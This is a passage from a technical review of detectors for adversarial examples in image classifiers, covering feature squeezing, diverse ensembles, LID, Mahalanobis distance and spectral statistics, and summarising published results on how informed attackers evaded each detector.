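Rounding to one bit turns every value into 0 or 1, so if an attacker raises a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, the squeezer still rounds it to 0. This removes small changes to many pixels but leaves large changes to a few. Median smoothing removes those isolated changes by replacing each pixel with the median of a small window, often two by two pixels. For colour photographs, Xu and colleagues added non-local smoothing, which finds similar patches within a larger area and averages them.

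The score is the largest difference that any squeezer produces:

s(x) = max ‖g(x) − g(xⱼ)‖₁, taken over all squeezers j,

where g(x) is the list of class probabilities for the original and g(xⱼ) the list for the copy from squeezer j. The L1 norm, written ‖·‖₁, adds up the absolute differences. The score is 0 if the lists are identical and 2 if the classifier is certain of one class for the original and of another for the copy.

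Suppose a classifier sorts images into three classes, cat, dog and ship. For an attacked photograph of a cat, it gives the probabilities (0.05, 0.92, 0.03), and for the smoothed copy (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). The score is 0.75 + 0.77 + 0.02 = 1.54. For an unaltered photograph, the probabilities might be (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) and (0.86, 0.10, 0.04), for a score of 0.08. With the threshold of 1.14 that Xu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the detector flags only the attacked image. A change of label alone is not enough to trigger the detector, since a move from (0.40, 0.55, 0.05) to (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) changes the label but gives a score of only 0.30.

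Xu and colleagues set the thresholds on clean images, aiming for a false-positive rate of at most 5%, and tested the detector on up to eleven attacks that were not designed to evade it.

| Images | Threshold | Successful attacks flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.21 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The thresholds differ so much because squeezing hardly affects the digits, which are already almost black and white, but does affect photographs. Two-by-two smoothing lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.8% to 89.3%. The detector has to allow for these harmless disagreements, so it misses more attacks when the limit on false alarms is stricter. At a false-positive rate of 1.28%, it caught 61.9% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10.

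On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing caught at least 98% of successful C&W images but only 21% of FGSM images. Xu and colleagues suspect that it misses FGSM images because FGSM makes larger changes, which survive the cleaning. The detectors in the previous section showed the reverse pattern, catching FGSM images easily but having trouble with C&W.

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, showed that C&W images can evade feature squeezing too. The C&W attack lets the attacker set the margin by which the wrong class's logit must exceed all the others. Xu and colleagues had used a margin of 10. Sharma and Chen raised it but did not otherwise tailor the attack to the detector. On CIFAR-10, the share of images that fooled the classifier and passed the detector rose from 32% at a margin of 10 to 78% at 30 and 96% at 50. The mean L2 distance rose from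 0.27 to 1.42, but Sharma and Chen judged the visible distortion to be minimal. The high detection rates for C&W therefore depended on the attack stopping soon after it changed the label.

### Ensembles trained to disagree

A group of models that judge the same input is called an ensemble. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, trained five networks together to agree on clean images and disagree on perturbed ones. They minimised

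J = mean of −ln pₙ(y | x) + λ · mean of pₙ(x̃) · pₘ(x̃).

The first mean is over the networks n and is small when each gives the correct label y a high probability on the clean image x. The second is over all pairs of networks. It multiplies the two networks' probabilities for each class on x̃, a copy of x with random noise, and adds up the products. The sum is 1 if both networks are certain of the same class and 0 if they are certain of different ones. The constant λ sets how much disagreement counts relative to accuracy. Training does not require adversarial images.

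The detector combines the answers by rank voting. Each network gives rank 0 to its most probable label, 1 to the next, and so on. The detector adds up the ranks for each label, and the smallest sum is the score. If all five networks rank "cat" first, the score is 0. If three rank "cat" first, two rank it third, and no other label has a lower sum, the score is 4. Bagnall and colleagues flagged scores above 2 on MNIST and above 5 on CIFAR-10, so an image with a score of 4 would be flagged on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

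The ensemble flagged 99.8% of FGSM images on both collections, and 0.9% of clean digits and 4.6% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs. However, it also flagged 39% of photographs with harmless random noise, because its networks had been trained to disagree about noise. It did worse against C&W images made by an attacker unaware of the defence. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 6.4% of them and misclassified half of the rest, so about 47% of the attacked images were misclassified without being flagged. Training on random noise had not made the networks disagree about optimised perturbations.

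Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble*, created disagreement by giving each network a different set of classes to tell apart. They recorded which wrong labels FGSM images of each class tended to receive. If attacked aeroplanes were usually labelled as birds or ships, for example, one specialist learned the classes in that group and another learned the remaining classes. They also added one generalist trained on all classes, so K classes need up to 2K + 1 networks, or 21 for ten classes.

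If every network that knows a class votes for it, the system averages the answers of those networks and is usually confident. If no class gets all its possible votes, the system averages the answers of all M networks. Abbasi and colleagues proved that the confidence in any class then stays below

0.5 + 1/(2M).

Each class can get at most about half of the M votes, because each pair of specialists splits the classes between them. When the networks disagree, the leading class gets fewer votes than this maximum, so its vote count m is below M/2 + 1/2. Each network that votes for the class adds a probability of at most 1 to the sum being averaged. The proof assumes that the other networks add almost nothing, since neural networks tend to assign very high probability to their first choice. The average is then at most m/M, which is below 0.5 + 1/(2M).

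With the full set of 21 networks, the assumption is unnecessary. Only 11 networks can predict any given class. When the networks disagree, at least one of those 11 predicts another class, so it gives this one a probability of at most 0.5. The class's average probability across all 21 networks therefore cannot exceed (10 + 0.5)/21 = 0.5, and a fixed threshold of 0.5 flags every disagreement without tuning. The proof does not cover an attacker who makes all 11 networks predict the same wrong class.

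The specialists misclassified and failed to flag 25.7% of CIFAR-10 FGSM images made for a separate network, compared with 36.6% for five ordinary networks and 59.4% for one. But they made more errors on clean images, rejecting a correct answer or accepting a wrong one in 21.3% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the single network.

### What makes models differ

Training networks of different designs doesn't guarantee that they make different mistakes. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, attribute this to the many patterns in training data that mean nothing to people but predict the right label well. Networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same patterns, even if their parameters have little in common, so an attacker who disturbs one of these patterns affects all the networks that learned it.

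One measure of how similarly two models behave is Cohen's kappa, written κ, which has nothing to do with kurtosis. It corrects the rate of agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of inputs to which both models give the same label. To obtain pₑ, the share expected by chance, one multiplies the two models' frequencies for each label and adds up the products. If two models use ten labels equally often, pₑ is 0.1, and agreement on 46% of inputs gives κ = 0.4. A value of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

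Wei and Liu computed κ on examples that models get wrong. Among their ImageNet classifiers, the most similar pair was VGG-16 and VGG-19, two depths of the same design, with κ = 0.46. The least similar pair, VGG-16 and MobileNet, a compact design for phones, still had κ = 0.24, so even very different designs shared many of their mistakes.

Their detector, XEnsemble, combines both kinds of disagreement. It makes several cleaned copies of an image, for instance by smoothing it or rotating it by 12 degrees, and passes them to a team of models with a low average κ. If enough answers agree, the system returns the common label, and otherwise it flags the image. On CIFAR-10, the best team correctly labelled or flagged 93% to 100% of the images from each of eleven attacks. This success rate looks less impressive on unattacked ImageNet photographs, where XEnsemble gave the right label for 71.5% and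 flagged another 17.5%. Wei and Liu count those flags as successes too, although the user gets no label for the flagged images.

Choosing a team by κ can only make use of differences that already exist. Developers can also train models to differ:

- Decorrelated features. Wiedeman and Wang added a term to the training loss that penalises linear correlation between the internal features of different networks. Each network then has to find patterns that the others do not use.
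- Separate frequency bands. They also filtered the input so that each network received only slow or only fast variations in the signal.
- Gradient alignment. Kariyappa and Qureshi trained ensembles with a penalty for loss gradients that point in similar directions, so that a change that fools one model should do less to the others. Abbasi and colleagues object that comparing the gradients of every pair for every training image takes a lot of computation.
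- Rearranged inputs. Alam, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries*, cut images into blocks, shuffled the blocks and trained a second model on the result. When they mapped this model's gradients back onto the original image, the gradients looked clearly different from the first model's.

Wiedeman and Wang tested their methods on two collections of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), one with a single channel and four diagnostic classes and the other with twelve channels and nine classes. An ordinary PGD attack leaves square steps that no heart would produce, so Wiedeman and Wang also used an attack that smooths its perturbations. Their uncertainty score is high when the networks are individually confident but contradict one another, and a system could send recordings with high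 scores to a clinician.

On the single-channel recordings, decorrelation made the ensemble more accurate under strong attacks than an ensemble of independently trained networks. Splitting the frequencies made the ensemble better at being certain when it was right and uncertain when it was wrong, but did not improve its accuracy. Under strong attacks, the ensemble was best at this when both methods were combined. Decorrelation added about 10 minutes to each network's training time of roughly 355 minutes, far less than adversarial training requires.

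Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, adapted a method that manufacturers use to find defective products. A ready-made ResNet-18, called the teacher, extracts features from each image, and several other networks, called students, are trained only on clean images to reproduce those features. The score is the L2 distance between the teacher's features and the students'. The students match the teacher well on clean images, so a large distance suggests an adversarial input. The students have a different design from the teacher, which is meant to keep them from accidentally reproducing its response to a perturbation.

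On two of four image collections, this detector did better than three established detectors. On the other two, it did about as well as they did when the perturbations were large. Small perturbations tend to produce low scores, and Rojas suggests handling them with robust training and other methods.

### When the attacker knows every member

An attacker who knows all the models does not need to rely on adversarial inputs transferring from one model to another. The attacker can add up the models' losses and minimise the sum, as if the ensemble were one large network. The defender still has to run every model on every input.

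| Detector | Network runs per input | Result when the attacker knew all members |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing (Xu and colleagues) | 3 on MNIST, 4 on photographs | Evaded for 68% to 100% of digits, depending on the threshold and model |
| Ensemble trained to disagree (Bagnall and colleagues) | 5 | About half of attacked CIFAR-10 images misclassified without a flag |
| Specialists (Abbasi and colleagues) | Up to 21 for ten classes | 7% to 34% of attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10, but all did against an earlier version on MNIST |
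| XEnsemble (Wei and Liu) | 12 or more | Every attack succeeded, in a test without the cleaned copies |
| Decorrelated networks (Wiedeman and Wang) | One per member | Did better than an ordinary ensemble under strong attacks |
| Teacher and students (Rojas) | One for the teacher and one per student | Held on two of four image collections |

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, carried out the attack on feature squeezing that succeeded for every digit. Rounding the colours makes an attack harder, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same and gives the attacker no gradient to follow. Their search ignored the rounding, but they checked after each step whether the rounded image also fooled the classifier, and they restarted from several random points. On MNIST, the mean L2 distance from the original image rose from 1.38 without a defence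 to 4.76 with it. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.21 to 0.60, a change that is still hard to see. On the detector's score, where higher means more suspicious, the attacked photographs averaged 0.168 and the originals 0.225.

Xu and colleagues replied that the attack had been tested on MNIST against a threshold of 0.31, about a hundred times higher than their final threshold of 0.0029. With their own model and the final threshold, the attack succeeded for 68% of digits, and for 24% to 44% when the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label. Many of the results no longer looked like the original digits. When they clipped the perturbations to an L∞ budget of 0.3, the success rate fell to 1% or less. But the attack was designed to keep the L2 distance small, and one that searched within the L∞ budget from the start might succeed more often. They did not run this test on photographs, where the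 threshold is much looser.

They also tried changing the rounding cut-off at random, so that the attacker could not know how the detector would squeeze a given digit. This reduced the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%, as Carlini and Wagner had expected randomness to make attacks harder. An attacker who optimised for three possible cut-offs at once raised the rate to 47%, but had to make larger changes to the digits.

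Bagnall and colleagues attacked their own ensemble by jointly maximising the classification error and the agreement between networks. With a perturbation budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, the attack left 49% of the images misclassified and unflagged. About 15% of clean images were also misclassified and unflagged, because the networks were not very accurate.

The two results for specialists probably differ because the attacks did. Abbasi and colleagues used FGSM and related methods with two to ten steps. He and colleagues had attacked the 2017 version with a C&W-style search that could run for many more steps, looking for an image that the generalist and all the relevant specialists would assign to the same wrong class. They found one for every digit, though they had to change the digits more than for a single classifier (the mean L2 distance was 81% higher). They also found that images built to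 evade one detector often evade others, so a combination of separate detectors can fail in the same way.

Rojas's informed attacker used PGD with the detector's score added to the objective. On two of the four datasets, the teacher–student detector and the three detectors compared with it all failed. On the other two, only the teacher–student detector withstood the attack, though no one else has yet reported trying to break it.

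Keeping some of its models secret from the attacker helped XEnsemble. When the attacker knew the protected model and two of the five others, the defence succeeded in 61% of cases with a fixed team of models and in 84% when it drew a new team at random for each image. When the attacker knew all the models, the defence failed in every case with either kind of team.

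## Distances between activations, 2018–2021

A classifier's last layer divides the space of possible activations into one region per class. Each region is much larger than the part that clean images of the class occupy. An attacked photograph of a dog gets the label "cat" if its activations fall anywhere in the cat region, and they may be far from the activations of real cats. A detector can therefore measure how far an input's activations lie from those of clean examples and flag the input if the distance is too large.

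Feinman and colleagues' 2017 kernel density score already measured distance between activations, but it failed on CIFAR-10, where most attacked images landed in a dense part of the wrong class. Later detectors changed the distance measure and used activations from many layers instead of one. Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, explain why several layers might help. An attacked image starts out almost identical to its original but ends up among images of another class, so at some layer it has to leave the path that clean images follow. An earlier layer may therefore reveal the attack even if the final activations look normal.

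### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, looked at how an input's neighbours are spaced. If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat sheet it quadruples the number, and in ten dimensions it multiplies it by 1,024. In a space of many dimensions, nearly all the neighbours are therefore close to the outer edge of the search area. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) works backwards from the distances to the number of dimensions:

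LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / r_k)]⁻¹,

where rᵢ is the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour, r_k is the distance to the farthest of the k neighbours, and the logarithm is natural.

Suppose an input has four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The ratios to the farthest are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, their logarithms average −0.59, and the LID is about 1.7. A second input has no close neighbours and is almost equally far from all four, at distances of 3.6, 3.8, 3.9 and 4. The logarithms of its ratios average −0.045, and its LID is about 22.

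Unlike a density score, LID depends only on the ratios between the distances, so distances of 10, 20, 30 and 40 also give 1.7. Ma and colleagues drew an example of two points with the same number of neighbours, the same mean distance to them and the same kernel density, but the normal point had an LID of 1.53 and the adversarial one 4.36.

Ma and colleagues took a higher value as a sign of an attack because clean images vary in a limited number of ways, so their activations should lie near surfaces with few dimensions. An attacker can change every pixel separately, which tends to push the image off its surface. Its nearest neighbours then probably come from several surfaces, which together span more dimensions than any one alone. They had not proved this argument, and they went on to test it.

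Their detector compares an input with a random batch of 100 clean training images and computes one LID estimate per layer from the 20 or 30 nearest neighbours. Their CIFAR-10 network had 26 layers, counting the input and operations such as dropout, so each image produced 26 estimates. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these estimates into a probability, then separates attacked images from clean and randomly noisy ones. In that network, the difference appeared only in the late layers and was clearest in the last.

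The tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Against the C&W attack, LID's AUROC was 0.992 on MNIST, 0.989 on CIFAR-10 and 0.976 on SVHN. Feinman and colleagues' combination of density and dropout uncertainty scored 0.954, 0.938 and 0.907 on the same datasets. On CIFAR-10, LID did less well against a one-step gradient attack (0.824) and against BIM, an iterated version of FGSM, when BIM stopped as soon as the label changed (0.825). When BIM ran for a fixed 50 steps, LID's AUROC was 0.998.

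### Mahalanobis distance

Activations vary more in some directions than in others, and many rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for both, whereas straight-line distance treats all directions alike.

Imagine a layer with just two units. For clean cats, both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so when one is high the other usually is too. Image A has activations (1, 1) and image B has (1, −1). Both lie at a straight-line distance of 1.41 from the mean. For two such units with values a and b, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

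(a² − 2 · 0.9 · ab + b²) / (1 − 0.9²),

which gives 1.05 for A and 20 for B. Neither value of B is unusual alone, but clean cats almost never show this combination.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector on this distance. For each layer, they calculated the mean activations μ_c of every class c in the training data, and a single covariance matrix S that all classes share. The matrix records how much each activation varies around its class mean and how the activations vary together. The layer's score is the squared distance to the nearest class,

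d(x) = min (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c), taken over all classes c,

where f(x) is the list of activations, averaged over the positions in the image so that each filter contributes one number. Before scoring, the detector shifts the image slightly in the direction that reduces this distance, because Lee and colleagues found that this can separate normal and abnormal images more clearly. A logistic regression then gives each layer a weight and adds up the scores. Layers that don't help get a weight near zero.

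The method assumes that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Lee and colleagues justified this by showing that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to class probabilities of the same form as the softmax function. Other distributions also lead to that form, so a softmax output doesn't imply Gaussian activations. They found better evidence by experiment, when assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean, in Mahalanobis distance, was about as accurate as the network's own classification.

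Like Hendrycks and Gimpel's score for pixels, this distance reacts strongly to small deviations in directions where clean data hardly vary.

Lee and colleagues tested their detector on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes), using two kinds of network and four attacks: FGSM, BIM, C&W and DeepFool, which computes a minimal change that pushes an input across a class boundary. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, their detector's AUROC against C&W was 0.958, compared with 0.822 for LID. Ma and colleagues had reported 0.989 for LID against C&W, also on CIFAR-10 but with a different network, so a detector's score on one network is a poor guide to its score on another.

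The detector also flags unfamiliar images that nobody has attacked. Lee and colleagues showed house numbers to the CIFAR-10 network and set the threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of normal images. Using only the distance in the last layer, it flagged 54.5% of the house numbers. The full method, with weights trained for this task, flagged 96.4%. This is useful if the system should refuse all unfamiliar images, not only attacked ones. *Revisiting JBShield*, a 2026 study of jailbreak defences, still describes the distance as a standard score for detecting adversarial inputs.

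### How logits shift under noise

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) measured how activations change when the detector adds random noise to the image. They expected an adversarial perturbation to fit the exact pixel values so closely that noise would partly undo it and move the activations back towards the original class.

Let y be the label the model gives, z another class, and η the noise. The test follows the gap between the two logits, f_z − f_y, and calculates its change:

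g(x, η) = [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)].

It averages this over many noisy copies, subtracts the mean change for clean training images of class y, and divides by the standard deviation of those changes. It flags the image if the result exceeds the threshold for any class z. Each pair of classes has its own threshold, because noise makes some pairs easier to confuse than others.

Suppose the model labels an adversarial image of a dog "cat", with a logit of 9 for cat and 6 for dog. Averaged over noisy copies of the image, the logits are 7.5 and 6.5, so the gap (dog minus cat) moves from −3 to −1, a change of 2. If clean cat images show a mean change of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standardised score is 4. The model still labels the noisy copies "cat", so a detector that checked only for a change of label would miss the attack. Roth and colleagues found that noise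 typically raised the probability of the original class faster than that of any other, but not enough to make it the model's first choice.

One reason for the drift is that an attacked image remains close to its original. For PGD images with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the distance to the original was about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the collection. Roth and colleagues also found that attacked images were slightly farther from a class boundary than natural images, at a mean L2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27, so closeness to a boundary does not appear to explain the drift.

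Against PGD, the test detected between 93.8% and 99.1% of attacked images on three CIFAR-10 networks, with false-positive rates of 0.2% to 1.4%. On five ImageNet networks, it detected at least 99.6%, with false-positive rates of 0.3% to 1.9%. The direction of the drift also indicates the original class. With labels corrected by a classifier trained on this drift, the best CIFAR-10 network was 92.7% accurate on attacked images, compared with 55.2% for an adversarially trained network of the same design.

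### Training on one attack and meeting another

LID and the Mahalanobis detector both need adversarial images to train the logistic regression that weights the layers. The neighbour distances, class means and covariance come from clean data. Roth and colleagues' noise test needs no adversarial training images, but the classifier that restores labels needs them.

Lee and colleagues tested the logistic regression after training it only on FGSM, the simplest of the attacks. The table gives the AUROC for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

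| Attack in the test | LID, trained on the same attack | LID, trained on FGSM | Mahalanobis, trained on the same attack | Mahalanobis, trained on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.963 | 0.954 | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool | 0.885 | 0.719 | 0.916 | 0.781 |
| C&W | 0.822 | 0.775 | 0.958 | 0.939 |

Both detectors performed well against BIM, which repeats the FGSM step. Their performance dropped most against DeepFool, which makes much smaller changes. The Mahalanobis detector's largest drop was on SVHN, where its AUROC against DeepFool fell from 0.957 to 0.722.

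A detector trained on one attack can also do worse than chance on another. In Ma and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a detector based on dropout uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.973 against the 50-step version of BIM when trained on that attack. When trained on the one-step attack, its AUROC fell to 0.027, so it ranked nearly every attacked image as less suspicious than the clean ones. The one-step attack tends to leave the model uncertain, so the detector learned to treat uncertainty as a sign of attack. The 50-step attack pushes an image so far into the wrong class that the model becomes more certain than it is about clean photographs. LID trained on the one-step attack still reached 0.916 against the 50-step attack.

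The noise test's performance dropped less. On one CIFAR-10 network, it caught 95.0% of the usual L∞ PGD images, 96.1% of images from an L2 version of PGD and 91.6% of C&W images. For C&W, however, the false-positive rate rose from about 1% to 4.8%. Roth and colleagues had calibrated the test on L∞ perturbations and thought that calibrating it on L2 ones would probably improve the C&W result. The choice of attack therefore still affected the test somewhat, even though it isn't trained on attacks.

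### Eight detectors side by side

These results come from the detectors' inventors, who used different networks and attack settings. In 2021, Aldahdooh and colleagues tested eight detectors on the same four image collections, always against attackers who were unaware of the detector. The eight did not include the Mahalanobis detector or the noise test.

Three of the eight were supervised: LID, the combination of density and dropout uncertainty, and NSS, which uses statistics of natural images and had trained on PGD. The other five learned only from clean images. They were feature squeezing and these four:

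- MagNet compresses and reconstructs the image, and flags it if the reconstruction is poor.
- DNR trains extra classifiers on several layers and rejects inputs about which they are not confident.
- SFAD combines confidence and uncertainty with a check for disagreement between the detector and the model.
- NIC learns the normal activations of each layer and the normal transitions from one layer to the next.

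The table shows the average share of successful attacks that each detector caught, over 17 to 19 attack settings per collection, with its average false-positive rate in brackets. In these settings, the attacker had full access to the classifier. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout | 53% (2.3%) | 46% (3.9%) | 49% (8.6%) | 31% (1.9%) |
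| LID | 76% (1.2%) | 67% (10.0%) | 59% (10.8%) | 46% (8.1%) |
| NSS | 77% (0%) | 48% (6.6%) | 54% (0.5%) | 45% (21.9%) |
| Feature squeezing | 95% (5.3%) | 44% (5.1%) | 35% (5.1%) | 29% (5.3%) |
| MagNet | 79% (0.2%) | 10% (0.8%) | 40% (0.5%) | 1% (0.9%) |
| DNR | 67% (10.0%) | 27% (10.0%) | 34% (10.0%) | Not tested |
| SFAD | 90% (10.8%) | 52% (10.9%) | 50% (11.0%) | 35% (16.4%) |
| NIC | 99.8% (10.1%) | 79% (10.1%) | 86% (10.0%) | 100% (10.1%) |

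The false-positive rates differ too much for a simple ranking. NIC detected the most adversarial inputs on every dataset, but it also flagged one clean image in ten, far too many for a system that is rarely attacked. Its perfect result on Tiny-ImageNet covers attacks as different as PGD and changes to a few pixels, and is surprising enough to need independent checking.

LID had an advantage in this comparison because Aldahdooh and colleagues trained it separately for each attack and tested it on the same one. An operator doesn't know which attack is coming, so LID would probably do worse in use. Its results also varied widely between attacks, which can't be seen from the averages. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99.2% of L∞ PGD images with a budget of 16/255, at a false-positive rate of 0.3%. With a small L2 budget of 0.3125, it caught 51.8% and wrongly flagged 23.4% of clean images. For the weakest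 version of PGD, the trained detector flagged nothing.

Aldahdooh and colleagues concluded that distance-based methods work less well on high-dimensional data such as Tiny-ImageNet. They also thought that LID has trouble with very small perturbations because its training data include noisy images, which make clean and attacked images harder to tell apart.

### Images made on another model

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found that LID was ineffective on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against images made on a different network, even though attackers who rely on a substitute know less about the protected model. They also found limitations when the attacks varied in how confident the wrong answer was, a setting that Ma and colleagues had left for later work.

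In their 2021 comparison, Aldahdooh and colleagues measured the transfer problem using a substitute for their CIFAR-10 classifier that differed only by one extra dropout layer. They counted only the images that fooled the protected model.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 (L∞ budget) | Caught by LID, made on the protected model | Caught by LID, made on the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| BIM (8/255) | 88.1% | 3.8% |
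| BIM (16/255) | 98.6% | 1.3% |
| PGD (8/255) | 94.4% | 2.8% |
| PGD (16/255) | 99.2% | 0.8% |

A likely explanation is that BIM and PGD keep altering the image after its predicted label has changed, which drives the attacked model's activations to extreme values. LID may have learned to detect those extremes. An image made on the substitute can cross the protected model's class boundary without producing them. If so, the high detection rates depended on the attack having direct access to the model. Feature squeezing, which doesn't train on attacks, caught 54% of the BIM images made on the substitute at the smaller budget, compared with 9% of those made on the protected model.

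### Attackers who knew the score

Ma and colleagues also attacked their own detector, LID, with full knowledge of how it worked. The attack failed for all MNIST images and for more than 95% of the CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, even when the detector used only one layer. Aldahdooh and colleagues report that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner nevertheless evaded LID the same year. Lee and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis detector only against attacks that took no account of it, so their results don't show how well it would work against an attacker who knew about it.

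Roth and colleagues reported that their noise test still caught 71% to 81% of images from a fully informed attacker on CIFAR-10, with false-positive rates of 3% to 5%. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) wrote in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* that checking an image's response to noise was not enough by itself, and that almost all defences that worked against unaware attackers had failed against fully informed ones. Their detector also checked how many steps a deliberate attack needed to change the image's label. Natural images withstand random noise but need only a few such steps, and Yu and colleagues thought that an attacker would struggle to imitate both properties at once. In the worst of their main tests on ImageNet, the detector caught 49% of informed attacks at a false-positive rate of 20%.

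Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, including both detectors, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The thirteen used a range of ideas, not only detection. Informed attacks defeated all of them, and most of the defences added no robustness. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) studied several recent defences, including the noise test, and summarised the objection to that test: a test built for certain adversarial images need not work for all of them.

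By then, researchers were testing nearly all their new defences against informed attackers, which hardly anyone had done in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues found that these tests were often too weak because researchers had reused attacks on earlier defences without properly adapting them. Ma and colleagues had based their attack on the one against kernel density, and Roth and colleagues had based theirs on the one against dropout. No single attack strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that evaluators have to design an attack for each defence rather than rely on an automatic test.

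## Frequency spectra and kurtosis as fingerprints, 2020–2025

LID and the Mahalanobis detector score an input by its distance from clean examples. From 2020, several groups looked for fingerprints in the input's own statistics. They measured how strongly patterns of different sizes repeat across an image, and how often its pixels or activations take extreme values. Some of these fingerprints require no access to the model.

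### The Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform describes a row of pixels as a sum of waves. For a row of N pixels x₀, x₁, …, the coefficient for frequency k is

F(k) = Σ xₙ · exp(−2πikn/N), summed over n from 0 to N − 1,

where i is the square root of −1 and k is the number of cycles the wave completes across the row. Each coefficient is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the wave, and its phase gives the position of the wave's peaks.

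A row of four equal pixels, (10, 10, 10, 10), has magnitudes of 40, 0, 0 and 0 for frequencies 0 to 3. The row (11, 9, 11, 9) has magnitudes of 40, 0, 4 and 0. Each pixel has changed by one grey level, and the whole change appears at frequency 2. This is the highest frequency that four pixels can represent, because frequency 3 mirrors frequency 1 and always has the same magnitude. The row (9, 11, 9, 11) has the same magnitudes as (11, 9, 11, 9), but its phase at frequency 2 differs by half a cycle.

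For an image X of N by N pixels, the sum runs over rows and columns:

F(l, k) = Σ X(m, n) · exp(−2πi(lm + kn)/N).

A small change to an image can stand out in its frequency spectrum if the change follows a regular pattern, because its effects on individual pixels add up at one frequency. If an attacker changes every pixel of a 32-by-32 image by one grey level, alternating up and down in a chequerboard pattern, the magnitude at one frequency changes by up to 1,024. Random changes of the same size typically add only about 32 at any frequency.

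### Kurtosis and the shape of a distribution

Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance:

kurtosis = mean (x − x̄)⁴ / (mean (x − x̄)²)².

A set of ten values with eight zeros, one +1 and one −1 has a mean of 0. Its variance and fourth moment are both 0.2, so its kurtosis is 0.2/0.04 = 5. If the ten values instead alternate between +1 and −1, both moments are 1 and the kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value. FGSM moves each pixel up or down by the same amount, so its perturbation has a kurtosis close to 1 if increases and decreases are about equally common. Adding an independent perturbation of this kind to heavy-tailed data lowers the data's kurtosis.

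Several detectors describe the tails by fitting a generalized Gaussian distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|βx|^c). Here β sets the width and c, the shape factor, sets how quickly the tails fall off. The kurtosis depends only on c:

kurtosis = Γ(5/c) · Γ(1/c) / Γ(3/c)²,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial so that Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for whole numbers. With c = 1 the distribution is Laplacian, with a sharp peak and heavy tails, and the kurtosis is 24 · 1/2² = 6. With c = 2 it is the ordinary Gaussian, with a kurtosis of 3. As c grows, the distribution approaches a uniform one, with a kurtosis of 1.8. For this family of distributions, estimating c therefore amounts to measuring kurtosis.

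### The shape of activation distributions

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effective and Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples via Benford-Fourier Coefficients*, applied this idea to activations. (A different group, whose first author is also called Ma, introduced LID.) They assumed that a layer's activations follow a generalized Gaussian distribution for both clean and adversarial images, but with different shape factors. They argued that the shape factor is more stable than the mean and variance, which also differ between classes and image collections, even for clean images.

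Because c is hard to estimate directly, they measured a quantity that depends on it. For the M activations x₁, …, x_M of a layer, after subtracting their mean, the n-th Benford–Fourier coefficient is

aₙ = (1/M) Σ exp(−2πin · log₁₀|xₘ|).

The exponential repeats each time the logarithm rises by 1, so activations of 0.2, 2 and 20 all contribute the same. Tripling every activation turns each term of the sum by the same angle and leaves the magnitude |aₙ| unchanged. The overall scale therefore drops out. For a generalized Gaussian,

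|aₙ|² = Π 1 / (1 + (2πn / (ln 10 · (ck + 1)))²), multiplied over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The first coefficient has a magnitude of about 0.06 for Laplacian data, 0.17 for Gaussian data and 0.34 for nearly uniform data.

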